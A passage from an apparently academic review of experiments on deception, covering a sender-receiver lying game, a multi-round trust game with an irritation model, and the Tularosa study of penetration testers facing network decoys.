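Most of the figures so far come from calculations and simulations, in which the modeller decides how a misled player reacts to a surprise. To test the models on people, a researcher needs a player whose belief is known to be wrong, an opponent who can exploit it, and a record of play before and after the player notices. For the guard's game, this would mean telling volunteers that B is worth 1, having them play against informed attackers, and recording every choice until the volunteers changed their strategy.

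Few experiments do all of this, partly because many researchers refuse to lie to participants. Some give people a true but incomplete statistic, some warn them in vague terms, and some work with whatever expectations people already have. Others use a scripted opponent. *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences* has adolescents knowingly play a 15-round trust game against a computer avatar. The avatar is equally trustworthy in both versions of the game for the first five rounds, then behaves well in one and badly in the other. Because the change comes at a known round, a researcher can count how many rounds each person takes to react. However, the game has no deceiver, because the avatar follows a formula.

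### A lie saved for the important round

In Ettinger and Jehiel's theory of deception, players know an opponent's behaviour only on average over a group of situations, and those averages must be correct. Each player adopts the simplest explanation that fits the averages, that the opponent behaves the same way throughout the group. Because the averages are correct, checking them will never reveal that this explanation is wrong. The theory formalises the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), an early draft, defines deception as choosing actions to induce false inferences and then taking advantage of them.

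The modeller has to decide which situations a player groups together, and different groupings can give different predictions. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, discusses explaining the grouping within the theory as a possible next step.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested the idea on 417 people, mostly students in Paris. In each of 20 periods, a sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it, which could be false. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1 and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, while human senders earned more the further away it was. Period 5 counted five times as much as any other, and receivers learned the truth after every period.

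A fifth of the senders were computers that never lied. Receivers knew this and that human senders lied about half the time. The researchers kept the rate near half by giving each human sender 9, 10 or 11 lies to use up. In the guard example, a sender would be an informant who names the target of each night's raid, and period 5 would be the night when the warehouse holds five times its usual stock.

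A receiver who assumes that humans lie half the time in every period grows more trusting with each true message. After four of them, this receiver thinks the sender is a computer with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁴) = 0.8,

and so expects a lie in period 5 only one time in ten. A human sender who understands this will tell the truth four times and lie in period 5. If everyone were rational, receivers would expect the trick, so only 14% of human senders would use it, and it would earn no more than lying earlier.

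Of the human senders, 28% told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, while senders who lied sooner averaged 292. Receivers who had seen four true messages placed their answers about 0.29 away from the fifth message, but the best distance was about 0.5. By then, humans who had saved their lie slightly outnumbered computers, so the message was false about half the time.

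Among receivers who had seen no lie by period 4, 57% trusted the sender in period 5 at least as much as before. Another 24% had grown steadily more trusting but turned wary in period 5, and their choices earned an average of 695 points over the five periods, against 615 for the trusting group. Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results with a model in which a quarter of players are rational and the rest reason from averages. They chose that share to match the 28% observed among senders, so that match is not evidence for the model. The receivers are a better test. With the same share, the model predicts roughly the right number of wary receivers and predicts that they will earn 80 points more than the trusting ones, as they did.

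Their model also predicts that about 27% of human senders will save the lie in every version of the game. The table compares the observed results with the predictions for fully rational players.

| Version of the game | Human senders who would save the lie if everyone were rational | Human senders who did | Receivers who turned wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% | 24% |
| Only 10% of senders are computers | 7.5% | 25% | 25% |
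| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% | 30% |
| Receivers know what senders want | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 14% | 5% | 18% |

When period 5 counted ten times as much, the 19% almost exactly matched the rational model's prediction. But that model also predicts that the trick should become more common than in the standard game, and it became rarer. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither model explains how people played the shortest version. Most senders there seem to have lied at random, although the reasons for saving the lie hardly change when the later periods are removed.

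### After being fooled once

Receivers could not miss a lie, and a single lie proved that the sender was human. They used this evidence straight away. After a lie, their answers were on average 0.475 away from the message, which is close to ignoring it.

The pattern of lies across games was harder to see. If humans lied half the time in every period, a human sender would tell the truth four times and then lie in only one game out of 32. A receiver who met four human senders would have a 12% chance of seeing this at least once, so seeing it once would not be significant at the 5% level. The chance of seeing it twice would be only 0.6%.

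Each person played five games, with a new random partner each time. In the last two, only 3% of the receivers who had never met this trick turned wary in period 5, compared with 30% of those who had. Most of the second group had probably met it only once, so some people changed their model sooner than a cautious test would allow. But 48% of that group went on trusting. Learning was faster in the version where receivers knew what senders wanted, with 60% of those who had met the trick wary in the last two games. Chance largely decided who met a deceiver, so the groups are fairly comparable, although they were small.

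If everyone otherwise plays as Ettinger and Jehiel's model predicts, a sender who saves the lie earns about 441 points over five periods from a trusting receiver and 161 from a wary one. Lying in period 1 earns about 236 from either, so saving the lie is the better plan as long as fewer than about 73% of receivers are wary. In the version where receivers knew what senders wanted, saving the lie earned clearly more than other tactics in the first two games and about as much in the last three.

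These results support the assumptions that people exploit a predictable opponent and that misled players can hold a wrong model while seeing every move. They fit less well with planning models such as the football game of Shi and colleagues, in which the misled player learns the whole truth at the moment of detection. Many receivers saw the lie but kept the model that had led them to trust it. Knowing the sender's motive seems to have helped receivers work out why the sender lied at that point.

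### Refusing to cooperate after a disappointment

Receivers in that experiment could ignore a sender but could not punish one. The multi-round trust game allows punishment. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. An investor who feels cheated can punish the trustee by sending nothing in the next round.

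Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, analysed earlier recordings of 93 pairs. All the investors were healthy volunteers. Of the trustees, 38 were healthy and 55 had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves sudden breakdowns of trust. In one pair, the investor got a poor return in round 3 and sent nothing in round 4, and the same happened in rounds 6 and 7. A generous return in round 8 led the investor to send a little more, and the trustee then kept everything in round 10.

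Hula and colleagues had previously modelled such play as an interactive POMDP, in which each player learns how fair-minded the other is and plans ahead. That model seldom predicts that investment will suddenly stop. Given the earlier rounds of this pair's game, it produced an investment of zero in only 11% of simulated runs for round 4 and 13.5% for round 7.

They therefore added irritation to the model. Each player's irritation starts at zero, rises by a fixed amount whenever the partner's action is worse than the player expected, and falls by the same amount when it is better. The amount differs between people. An irritated player is more likely to act without planning ahead, caring about fairness, or using anything learned about the partner. With this rule, the model produced a zero in 43% of runs for round 4 and 53% for round 7.

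Irritation is similar to the alarm in Alon and colleagues' agent, since both are reactions to a mismatch that the player doesn't explain. But irritation is gradual, the partner can repair the damage, and only bad surprises cause it. A player with this rule would welcome a pool shark's early losses, whereas unexpectedly high earnings also trigger the agent's reward check. Hula and colleagues compare their rule with models that have no irritation at all, so their results do not show whether people ignore good surprises.

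The statistical evidence for the rule is moderate. Each decision has five options in the models, so guessing at random gives the real choice a probability of 20%. The original model gave investors' real choices a probability of about 27%. Adding an aversion to social risk raised this to 38%, and adding irritation raised it to 43%. For trustees, the three figures were 32%, 39% and 47%.

The full model needs seven parameters to explain each person's ten choices. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure, penalises extra parameters. In its usual form, the two parameters for irritation would add a penalty of 4.6 per person, while the better fit offsets only 2.6 of that for investors and 3.8 for trustees. Hula and colleagues use a small-sample version with a penalty of about 0.9, which favours including irritation. A likelihood-ratio test over the whole group also favours it.

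The model also points to an error by some trustees, who seemed to give almost no probability to an investor becoming irritated. In a simulation, a trustee of this kind missed the chance to make up for one poor return, and investments stayed low for the rest of the game. A trustee who allowed for irritation repaid more than the investor expected and restored cooperation. Among trustees with borderline personality disorder, 60% either felt no guilt or overlooked irritation, compared with 29% of the others. Hula and colleagues identified this type only after looking at the data, and were collecting new data to test it.

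The investors' behaviour supports the idea that people punish in the round right after a mismatch. It is weaker evidence about detection, because nobody planted a false belief and the "expected" action is the model's estimate.

### Professional attackers among decoys

The experiment closest to the guard's situation is *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues. More than 130 professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses by breaking in, each attacked a copy of the same simulated office network, which had 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but never let anybody in. They also told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

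Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, compared 123 of these people. The "informed" groups got the warning, as is clear from the rest of the paper, although one sentence assigns it to the groups with decoys. EternalBlue, in the table, is a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines.

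| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average successful break-ins reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average EternalBlue alerts | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys reduced the number of successful break-ins that people reported. The difference in stolen files fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

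Where decoys were present, they made up half of the machines and received 52% of the typed commands that named a machine's address, as one would expect if people couldn't tell decoys from real machines. This supports the assumption in Kulkarni and colleagues' graph games that a misled player chooses at random among moves that look equally good.

The participants may have missed the decoys because each failed attack was only weak evidence of one. In the group with no decoys and no warning, screen recordings show 235 success messages and 1,121 failure messages for EternalBlue, a success rate of about 17%. Every attempt on a decoy fails, so a failure is only about 1.2 times as likely on a decoy as on a real machine, and the likelihood ratio passes 20 only after 16 failures in a row. This calculation overstates the evidence, because attempts on a real machine without the weakness also fail every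 time.

People who faced decoys without being warned produced 3,015 failure messages, nearly three times as many as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept repeating failed attacks and blamed themselves or their tools. As many of them judged the network secure as insecure. They had noticed that something was wrong, but a well-protected network was the best explanation they considered, which is how a player ends up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

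Kulkarni and colleagues also assume that visiting a decoy teaches the misled player nothing. The experiment suggests this is reasonable for simple decoys and a single day's work. The assumption may not hold for a real attack, since more than half of the participants said a typical job takes them a week or more.

The decoys were also good sensors for the defender. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. On average, the first alert came within 12 minutes in the warned group and 21 minutes in the other.

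### Suspicion without an explanation

Comparing the groups separates the effect of deception from the effect of expecting it. The warning alone made no statistically significant difference, although some people blamed decoys that didn't exist. One participant whose network had no deception wrote, "This network was filled with deception."

Among people who faced decoys, the warned group aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys as the unwarned group, 3.4 on average against 1.7, and set off the first alert sooner. The warning was true and no live defender could react to it, so on average it should not have hurt anyone with the right model. One warned participant thought they had wasted a lot of time looking for the deception.

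Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work even better when attackers know that deception is present. The evidence that the warning failed to help participants is stronger than the evidence that it harmed them. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others, and the researchers count this as slower progress. But warned participants would also log in to fewer decoys if they were successfully avoiding them.

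The paper leaves out comparisons that were not significant, and several of those it reports have p-values just below 0.05, so a few may be due to chance. It also gives a p-value of 0.0034 for a difference in the use of a stolen administrator account, but the reported test statistic of 4.48 corresponds to about 0.034.

The wording of a warning seems to matter. In an earlier pilot study, people who were told specifically to expect decoys started more slowly. The vague warning in the main study seems to have prompted people to look for deception. A guard whose alarm has just gone off is in a similar position to the people who got the vague warning.

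The warning also gave people an excuse for failing. About 24% of the group with decoys and a warning reported mostly failures at the end of the day, slightly less than the 27% of the group with neither, even though the group with neither had made the most progress.

*The Tularosa Study* also included a second day to test whether beliefs last. The researchers removed the decoys for participants who had faced them and withdrew the warning from those who had received it. Testing the models requires this kind of before-and-after record, but the 2021 paper compares only the four first-day conditions.

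A related experiment, *The Moonraker Study* by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, used deception inside the machines themselves, for example by returning false output to certain commands. This stopped people from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. Their surprise shows that they noticed a mismatch, but not that they understood it.

Experts also disagree about how to respond to suspected deception. *Cyber expert feedback* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2023) analysed experts' written answers and found that few expected to encounter deception. If they suspected it, some would attack more and others less. People may not follow these stated intentions under pressure, but the answers still count against models in which every misled player responds the same way after an alarm. A planner could instead assign a probability to each response, as Vane's table does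 for an opponent's strategies.

### Simulated attackers

Simulations of hypergame-based defence show what would happen if attackers thought as the modeller supposes. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes several such models. In one, a hypergame from Ferguson-Walter and other researchers, the attacker and defender can also have different records of the moves made so far.

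In earlier work, Zhu and colleagues simulated a hypergame between an attacker and a defender to study how false beliefs lead the attacker to choose badly and fail. The simulation used a stochastic Petri net, a diagram of states in which events happen after random delays. In another model they describe, a defender answers an attacker's scans with a mixture of true and false results. The measure of success is the probability the attacker then assigns to each possible state of the system.

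Researchers can use these models to check whether a defence works as intended and which assumptions it is sensitive to. The models can't show whether people notice the mismatch, because the modeller wrote the rule for how the attacker's beliefs change. The same is true of the simulations of Li and colleagues' robot and Shi and colleagues' football match.

A penetration tester who runs into a decoy may retry the attack, blame the tools, decide that the network is secure, or start hunting for traps. A simulation with one updating rule covers only one of these responses. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues plan to use their experimental results to set the payoffs in models of decoys that adapt to the attacker.
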